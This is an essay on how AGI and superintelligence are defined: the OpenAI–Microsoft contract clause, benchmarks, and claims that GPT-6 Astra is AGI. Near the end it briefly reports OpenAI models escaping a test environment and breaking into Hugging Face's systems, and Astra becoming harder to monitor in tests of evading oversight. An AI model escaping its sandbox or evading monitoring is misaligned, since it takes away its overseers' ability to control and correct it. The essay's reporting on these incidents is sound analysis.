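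OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, another page on its website, uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder quotes the company as writing in March 2025 that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On that view, there is no obvious date on which a contract tied to AGI could change.

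### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would stop once OpenAI reached AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession when AGI seemed remote.

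The same announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each "to the world-expert level". The contract required less expertise. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's wording in the singular, so the contract required one system that could do all of this work, whereas a collection of specialised programs might together satisfy the charter.

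A further agreement in 2023 reportedly added a financial condition. The news site The Information saw documents stating that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion as an addition to the test of outperforming humans, in which case a very profitable but narrow product would still not qualify. Many people instead took the condition to mean that the companies had replaced intelligence with profit.

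The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of what a machine can do. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and the condition meant that it could not cut Microsoft off before its systems could generate enough profit to pay those backers in full. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, which California Insider reports from the trial, gives a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025. That figure covers Microsoft alone, but it is of the same order as the $100 billion. The condition also required judgment, because OpenAI needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to assess a forecast from a company that was losing money.

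Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried it would declare this too early. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month required an independent panel of experts to verify any such claim. The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would decide. The agreement also reduced how much depended on their verdict, and an amendment in April 2026 removed most of what remained.

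| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Licence to models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | until AGI | none; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| Access to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned in the announcement |

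In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, the companies agreed that revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI's April announcement, which does not mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, The Decoder reported the same, and no later change has restored it. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

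AGI may still matter in another contract, Amazon's February 2026 agreement to invest in OpenAI. Of that investment, $35 billion depends on conditions that are redacted in the public filing. Reuters cites a report that the money could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. GeekWire treats the AGI condition as speculation.

### Who wants a loose definition

OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified AGI would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a loose definition, which a system could meet early, and Microsoft had a reason to prefer a strict one. The profit condition and the panel both favoured Microsoft. If the reports about Amazon are right, OpenAI would again gain from a loose definition, because reaching AGI would bring in an investment.

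OpenAI's charter creates the opposite incentive. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival would meet that condition sooner under a looser definition of AGI.

People at OpenAI talked about AGI more freely than they acted on it. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had hardly noticed, but the contract still treated AGI as something yet to come. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" about four months after the payments stopped depending on AGI. That timing is equally consistent with money having made the company careful and with Astra simply being a much better model.

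Other industries have learned to avoid triggers like this. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the risk of a rare disaster in return for regular payments. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered, and later bonds moved towards events anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Drug companies likewise tie payments to regulatory approval by a certain date. But a clear trigger can miss the damage it is meant to cover, since the wind can be moderate at the weather station while houses a few miles away lose their roofs. Profit is a similarly imperfect measure of what an AI system can do. Two companies with equally capable systems might undercut each other until neither earned much, while a company with a weaker system and no competitors made large profits.

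### Nadella's growth rate and Amodei's "powerful AI"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed declarations of AGI in a February 2025 podcast. The Decoder quotes him calling self-awarded milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate of around 3%.

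Growth in world output is an attractive test because no AI company can train a model to inflate the figure. But the test is slow, and it would not identify the cause of the growth. A government ban would also cause a highly capable system to fail. A strict standard suited Microsoft while the clause was in force, so Nadella had an interest in the matter, but that does not make the standard a bad one.

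Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and work on tasks for days or weeks on its own, asking questions when needed. It has no body but can direct laboratory equipment or robots. Its owner can run millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed, which Amodei sums up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

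A company could show that it had built what Amodei calls "powerful AI" through expert-level results, long unsupervised projects and a count of the copies that the available chips can run, without selling anything. If it kept the system in the laboratory for a year, the system would meet Amodei's definition from the first day, but the economic growth rate that Nadella uses as his test would not change. Whether the system would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on whether "outperform" means that it could do better than people or that it already does their work.

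### The Remote Labor Index

A more direct approach is to give AI systems real jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version.

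In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 the top score was 41.3%, more than sixteen times as high. Anthropic reported it for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index tests several parts of the charter's definition well. The projects are economically valuable because somebody paid for them, and the agent works without help, so the test also captures autonomy. The index sets a slightly lower standard than "outperform", since matching the freelancer counts as success. It is a weaker test of "most" work, because the sample leaves out physical work, teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client along the way. Even on this sample, the best system succeeds on fewer than half of the projects. Each project also counts equally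 in the success rate, whatever the client paid for it. A perfect score would show that AI can do self-contained digital projects, but little about whether it can do nursing or run a company.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A system that fails most of these projects is unlikely to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because remote digital jobs suit it better than almost any other work. GPT-6 Astra's score of 21% counts against calling it AGI in the charter's sense. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI's launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

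A 41% success rate also does not mean that a firm can hand over 41% of its projects. A client who gives the agent ten projects gets back about four good ones and has to find out which four. The agent saves little if checking takes an expert nearly as long as doing the work, but the same success rate may be very valuable when mistakes are obvious and harmless.

AI models can also do more than they are used for. OpenAI calls this gap a "capability overhang" and reports that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user, although both have access to ChatGPT. At the 2026 trial, Brockman described the models as smart but "not fully connected to the world", according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). A model capable of settling an insurance claim cannot do so until the insurer gives it access to the files and the authority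 to pay, and the law may also require a person to sign.

The work left for people then limits how much faster a job can be done. If a job takes ten hours and AI reduces eight of them to almost nothing, a worker can finish at most five times as many jobs. If AI takes over only five of the ten hours, the limit is twice as many, however well it does its half. Amodei makes a similar argument about science in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take years, so even a data center full of geniuses would spend much of its time waiting.

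## Whether AGI has arrived, and whether the word is still useful

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that weekend, the company's president and the head of Nvidia, which supplies its chips, had both said AGI was here. Newer models have since overtaken Astra on some measures, but it is still the best test case for the word because it does very well by some of the definitions above and badly by others.

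### The September claims

Greg Brockman never quite announced AGI. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that AI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. According to Siegler, he told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added "I think we're there". He ended the briefing with the line quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These remarks are mostly predictions about how people will use the word, and no test result could prove them wrong.

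Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and said another 400,000 Nvidia processors were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang said it already could. Fortune (2026) reports that he hedged: "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." Few researchers would accept that as a definition of AGI, but it was a specific claim. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*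 (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, but it is more relevant to Fridman's question than most benchmarks are.

Huang offered no definition of AGI in September, and the AGI Society noted that Brockman's statement had none either. Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did have one, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show what Astra can or cannot do.

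### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over some seventy years. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to the Nilsson Employment Test, which requires a machine to do ordinary human jobs. The Society began by acknowledging that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it had no direct results for Astra on several other dimensions.

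The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The score on AutomationBench is 41.4%. A company that needs help with mathematics would therefore rate the same model higher than one that needs help with office work.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check.

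ARC-AGI-3 gives the most detailed evidence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's environments are small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two set-ups behind Astra's two scores:

- In the standard set-up, Astra can carry forward only the written notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000.
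- In the other, software keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9%, for about $19,000.

Preserving Astra's reasoning made more difference to its score than allowing it to reason more. In the standard set-up, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When its reasoning was preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning.

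The higher figure is the fairer comparison with people, who do not lose their train of thought between moves. The standard set-up is meant to compare models from different companies on equal terms, though ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. The 37-point gap shows how much Astra's ability depends on one feature of the software around it.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. To keep track of the games, Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. But Huxiu points out that it discards the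 notation after use, so nothing accumulates from one task to the next.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. When the foundation launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Reliability is a separate weakness. According to Huxiu, the longest job the model can do independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. An employer relying on the work will care more about the 70-minute figure, and may want a success rate well above 80%.

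The hardest test in the comparison comes from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that an AI's success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, converting written mathematical proofs into a checkable form, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In a post on Astra's release, reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had managed any of the tasks.

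That count may be too harsh. Astra's work on the fluid-flow proof is relevant to the task about proofs, and its ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the one about games, although neither shows that it can handle any proof or any video game, as the tasks require. Even if both tasks were counted as passed, Astra would still be six short.

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
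| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | nobody can compute the score, and it has no human level | no verdict possible |
| Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid | strong in mathematics and coding; needs a ranking against skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult | needs 100%; GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories | unlikely |
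| Chollet's efficient learning | near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning preserved; prior knowledge not counted | passes the test, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | about 21% on the Remote Labor Index | no |
| Nadella's 10% growth | world growth of around 3% | no |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | expert-level in places, unreliable on long jobs | not yet |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | one or two at most, against a pass mark of eight | no |
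| Agüera y Arcas's open-ended range of tasks | met, as earlier language models also met it | yes |

The table would have looked different a year earlier. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested a similar claim that AGI had arrived against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance could support the claim. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved just 24% of the private problems, too few to meet definitions based on learning new skills, and there was too little evidence about labour to apply the economic definitions. Since then, Astra has outperformed ordinary people on a newer test of learning, and the Remote Labor Index has supplied evidence about work, most of it unfavourable to the claim that AGI has arrived.

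### Has it arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. He and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that language models could already do many jobs nobody had directly trained them for. They accepted that these models had serious flaws, and compared them with ENIAC, a slow and awkward computer from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

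Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a route to every other task. A model that understands requests can, for example, use other programs for tasks it does poorly. One objection is that human minds do not work this way, since some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

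Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues made a related case in *Nature* in 2026, some months before Astra. They argue that we call people generally intelligent even though no one is perfect or has mastered every field, so a machine should not have to meet a standard that every human would fail. They conclude that machines are now generally intelligent by reasonable tests, including Turing's.

Their point refutes the demand for perfection and counts against any definition that requires the best skills of every profession. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about reliability because, although people make mistakes too, an employer usually has some idea of which mistakes a trained accountant will make.

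People who say AGI has arrived often add that sceptics keep raising the standard. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have judged today's systems humanlike or more than humanlike. The article cites cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that whenever machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people dismiss it as a mechanical trick. Hardly anyone reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025.

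Some of those changes to the standard were reasonable. Chess was treated as a test of thinking because people who play it well can generally think well about other things too. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without that broader ability, so chess stopped being evidence of it. A better question is whether someone changed the standard before or after seeing the result, and ARC Prize published its warning beforehand.

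Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The point about superintelligence is fair, since very few well-educated adults make Nobel-calibre discoveries. But the tasks come from a bet Marcus made with Brundage in 2024, before Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition in 2025. Marcus therefore chose the harder of two existing tests rather than inventing one to exclude Astra, though the bet also gives him a stake in the answer.

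Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, objects to how the machines learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. Language models have been trained on most of the internet. The ARC-AGI-3 result answers part of this objection, because Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, but the part about resources remains. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain through a whole 90-minute session would cost less than a cent. Each of Astra's runs through the test cost at least $17,000. Whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI. Efficiency is central to Chollet's definition, but OpenAI's charter doesn't mention it.

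Ben Goertzel complains that Astra lacks a creative spark. That is plausible as one user's experience of one model, but it is harder to maintain about OpenAI's systems as a group now that one of them has found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made a more testable prediction. He told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was sure somebody would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

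Other critics doubt the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers attributed some of Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation, which means tuning instructions to suit a test. This criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's figures for its own model than to those from ARC Prize, which ran its own evaluation and reported both the low score and the high one.

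On balance, Astra has the breadth that the early AGI researchers wanted but lacks the reliable performance that employers and governments usually have in mind. Anyone may call that AGI, but if early chatbots were already AGI, then AGI arrived without making any country dominant, and the first step in the argument from AGI to supremacy fails. Arguments about supremacy depend on a much more capable system than the one Agüera y Arcas describes.

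### A word that evidence cannot settle

Huxiu argues that the extent of the debate over whether AGI has arrived shows that it has not, because the debate would be over if a system had truly reached AGI. This would follow only if everyone used the same definition of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains why the dispute over whether AGI has arrived may never be settled. It borrows an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts, such as art, "essentially contested". Two critics can agree on every physical fact about an object and still disagree on whether it is art, because the word also expresses approval. "Intelligence" works in a similar way, so more evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself. The Astra episode fits this prediction well, since Brockman and ARC Prize accept the same ARC-AGI-3 scores but disagree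 on what to call them.

The paper leaves open whether AGI meets one of Gallie's conditions, an original example that all sides accept. The human mind is an obvious candidate, but people admire different things about it. Some admire its versatility, others how quickly a child learns or how much useful work an adult gets done. These preferences correspond fairly closely to the rival definitions of AGI.

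Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters still differ a great deal after they settle on a definition. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different views on timing and risk. A common definition would remove some of the confusion, but people would still disagree about how fast the technology will advance.

An essentially contested word can still be useful. "Democracy" is one such word, and countries that write it into their constitutions also specify who may vote and how often. Problems arise when someone attaches a consequence to the word without such specifics, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with "AGI".

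### Who gains from the vagueness

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the industry, think the vagueness has a purpose. In their Tech Policy Press essay, they describe AGI as a cover for abandoning the social contract, because people who believe a machine will soon solve everything can put off dealing with today's problems. They cite the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who said AI's carbon emissions need not worry us because AGI will solve climate change. They also link such promises to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate then removed.

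In June 2025 Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description is now hard to apply to a model that can learn new games and operate a computer. Their political argument does not depend on that description, because a politician can use a future machine as an excuse for inaction whether or not the present one is impressive.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why the promise of AGI lasts so long. Ordinary hype fades when the promised product disappoints and attention moves on. In what the paper calls deep hype, the promise is that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined date, so nobody can check it in the present and investors can go on believing. Vagueness also helps, because promoters can rename a general-purpose product or aim it at a new market, while a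 narrowly defined one such as insulin either works or fails.

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman gave an example of such renaming. He called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and said that his colleagues talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". The deep-hype account would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that OpenAI's models improved and the word "AGI" no longer distinguished one from the next. A general weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any behaviour by a company. It also assumed, in 2025, that AGI was not technically feasible, an assumption that is much harder to defend after Astra.

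Walsh agreed with Altman about the term but thought it mattered a good deal to OpenAI, which he said needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Governing without the word

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, extends this complaint to policy. He argues in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that the idea of AGI distorts and distracts from the regulation of digital technology. Regulators can inspect a hiring program or a weapons system, but not an all-purpose mind that may not exist. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar argument about research. They say that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus and lets people put off deciding what they want AI to do and for whom. They want researchers to name specific goals and accept that there will be many.

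The best defence of the word comes from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination. A driver who starts far away knows which way to go, and the area's unclear borders matter only on arrival, when someone has to decide whether a particular suburb counts. Similarly, "AGI" was a useful name for a direction while machines were nowhere near it. In 2010, colleagues understood that someone who said "AGI" wanted breadth rather than a better chess program.

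Irving's comparison is persuasive about the past, but it also explains why the word is failing now, since most of the decisions that depend on it must be made near the border. A planner in 2015 could prepare for "AGI, sometime this century" without defining it, but a lawyer drafting a contract around the term in 2026 needs a definition.

Policy advice also depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues separate three things that people call AGI: a technical capability, its deployment across the economy, and the transformation of society. They advise governments to base safety and security measures on what systems can do, and workforce policy on observed effects in the labour market. An official who thinks of AGI as mass deployment may therefore wait for job losses before acting, and be too late to prevent a cyberattack by a system that has not displaced any workers.

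They propose setting concrete triggers in advance instead. If AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they come to do more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumed slow progress. These triggers still need some interpretation. An AI system has already translated a program of 500,000 lines in under two weeks, which would surely have taken human programmers longer. Whether that meets the first trigger depends on how much help the system had. An official could find that out by asking the people involved, but asking them wouldn't settle whether the system is "AGI".

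Astra shows how such a rule works. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity when it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Astra was the first model to reach it. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, Axios reports, and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. That delay, in August, resulted from a defined threshold, whereas the headlines in September were about AGI, which has no definition.

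Thresholds of this kind also have weaknesses. OpenAI wrote this one and judged its own model against it. According to The Next Web, the company has been rewriting the framework since July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident happened during testing, where a rule about releases does not apply. Governments had little say over Astra. An American executive order from June lets developers voluntarily show a model to federal agencies up to 30 days before a broad release, and the European Commission's powers begin once a model is on the market.

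A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. People who worry about AGI as a whole often fear abilities that nobody has listed, or several moderate ones in combination. And a threshold works only if tests can detect that a model has crossed it. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

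## Superintelligence as researchers, companies and governments define it

Superintelligence, the term Sam Altman now prefers to AGI, is the older of the two ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore far surpass the best human at every intellectual activity. One that outperformed every physicist, general and novelist but did worse than people at some other intellectual activity would not qualify.

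The best-known modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" means an intellect could fall short in a few domains, such as humour, and still qualify. Because Bostrom wrote "intellect" rather than "machine", the definition could also cover an enhanced human brain or an organisation. Other writers adjust the wording to suit their subject. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) limits the range to "economically relevant" domains and notes that researchers have no agreed definition.

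| Definition | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | far | anyone, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Top general level of the DeepMind grid, 2023 | by any margin | every human | most cognitive tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | significantly | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
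| Roussel and colleagues, 2026 | greatly | humans | virtually all economically relevant domains |

Nobody has quantified "far", "greatly" or "significantly". The DeepMind grid avoids the problem because its top level requires only that a system outperform every human. A machine slightly better than the best human at most tasks would therefore reach that level without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

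### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a biological one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Waiting a day for a laboratory result would feel like 27 years for such a brain.

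A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares this difference in intelligence to the one between humans and other animals, which lack complex language. Running a chimpanzee's brain faster, or assembling a million chimpanzees, would not produce a geometry proof.

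These distinctions help classify borderline cases. A chess engine doesn't qualify as a superintelligence because it surpasses people only at chess. A company is harder to classify. Boeing far surpasses any individual in several fields, since no engineer could design an airliner alone. But Bostrom compares a collective superintelligence with the best existing thinking systems, which include large companies. Adding people also doesn't help with every task. In 1999, more than 50,000 people in over 75 countries voted on the moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov and lost.

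Ten thousand AI agents of human level, working at human speed, would resemble a large company. If each ran 50 times as fast as a person, a speed within the range Dario Amodei expects, they could do such a company's yearly work in about a week, as long as they never had to wait for an experiment or a delivery. The group would be a strong candidate for superintelligence by speed and numbers, though it might still be unable to solve a problem that defeats every human team. Copies of one model can also share the same blind spots, so all ten thousand may make the same mistake. It is also unclear whether to judge the agents singly or as a group. Good remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

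### Google DeepMind's continuum

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum. They define progress along it by Legg and Hutter's score, which nobody can compute, so the continuum is a way of thinking about progress and cannot be used to measure it. It does imply that AGI need not become superintelligence on any particular day. A system may surpass the best humans in mathematics while an ordinary office worker still outperforms it at other things.

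The most familiar of the study's four routes to more capable AI is giving existing kinds of systems more compute. A larger model can learn more from its training text, and a model with more computing time per question can try more lines of reasoning. A second route is a new kind of system, which might fix weaknesses that extra compute leaves in place. A design that stored lasting memories, for example, could gain points in the domain where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research themselves. This would speed up the search for new designs, although people dispute whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The fourth is very large groups of AI systems, which could divide up work that no single system could finish.

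More compute fairly directly increases the speed of AI systems and the number that can run at once. Its effect on their quality is less certain, because better quality may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. This matters for claims about national leads, because a country can roughly count its rival's large data centers, but a new design could come from a small team and spread as soon as somebody published or stole it.

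### How far above human?

Most tests stop being useful once a system has passed the best humans. A percentile cannot show how far a system exceeds the best person in the comparison group, and an exam cannot distinguish between two systems that both answer every question correctly.

Chess avoids this problem because machines can play one another. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points against them, whether the two are beginners or engines. The best engines have ratings hundreds of points above the human record, although the comparison is rough because engines rarely play rated games against people. No such scale exists for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, where the participants may disagree about who did better.

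Researchers can measure some kinds of superintelligence by estimating how many experts would be needed to match a system's work, or how long they would need. This suits speed and collective superintelligence but fails for quality superintelligence, which no number of experts might be enough to match. The work can also be hard to check. People can confirm a proof they could never have found, because a computer can verify each step, but they have no comparable way to verify a forty-year economic plan. Superintelligence would therefore be easiest to demonstrate in fields where answers are easy to check, which are not necessarily the fields that decide wars or elections.

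### OpenAI's yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This is a more basic measure than performance on tasks.

Suppose a text continues with the words "the harbour", and a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 and then "harbour" a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the average probability per word (a geometric mean). Perplexity is one divided by this average, which is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

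Labs usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a perplexity of 4 becomes about 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes about 0.69.

Pachocki connects prediction with intelligence through compression. A word that a model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a word assigned 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts better could therefore store "the harbour" in two bits instead of four. To compress text about chemistry or court cases, a model has to learn regularities in chemistry and law. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely use the intelligence that training on prediction produces.

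According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he also published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

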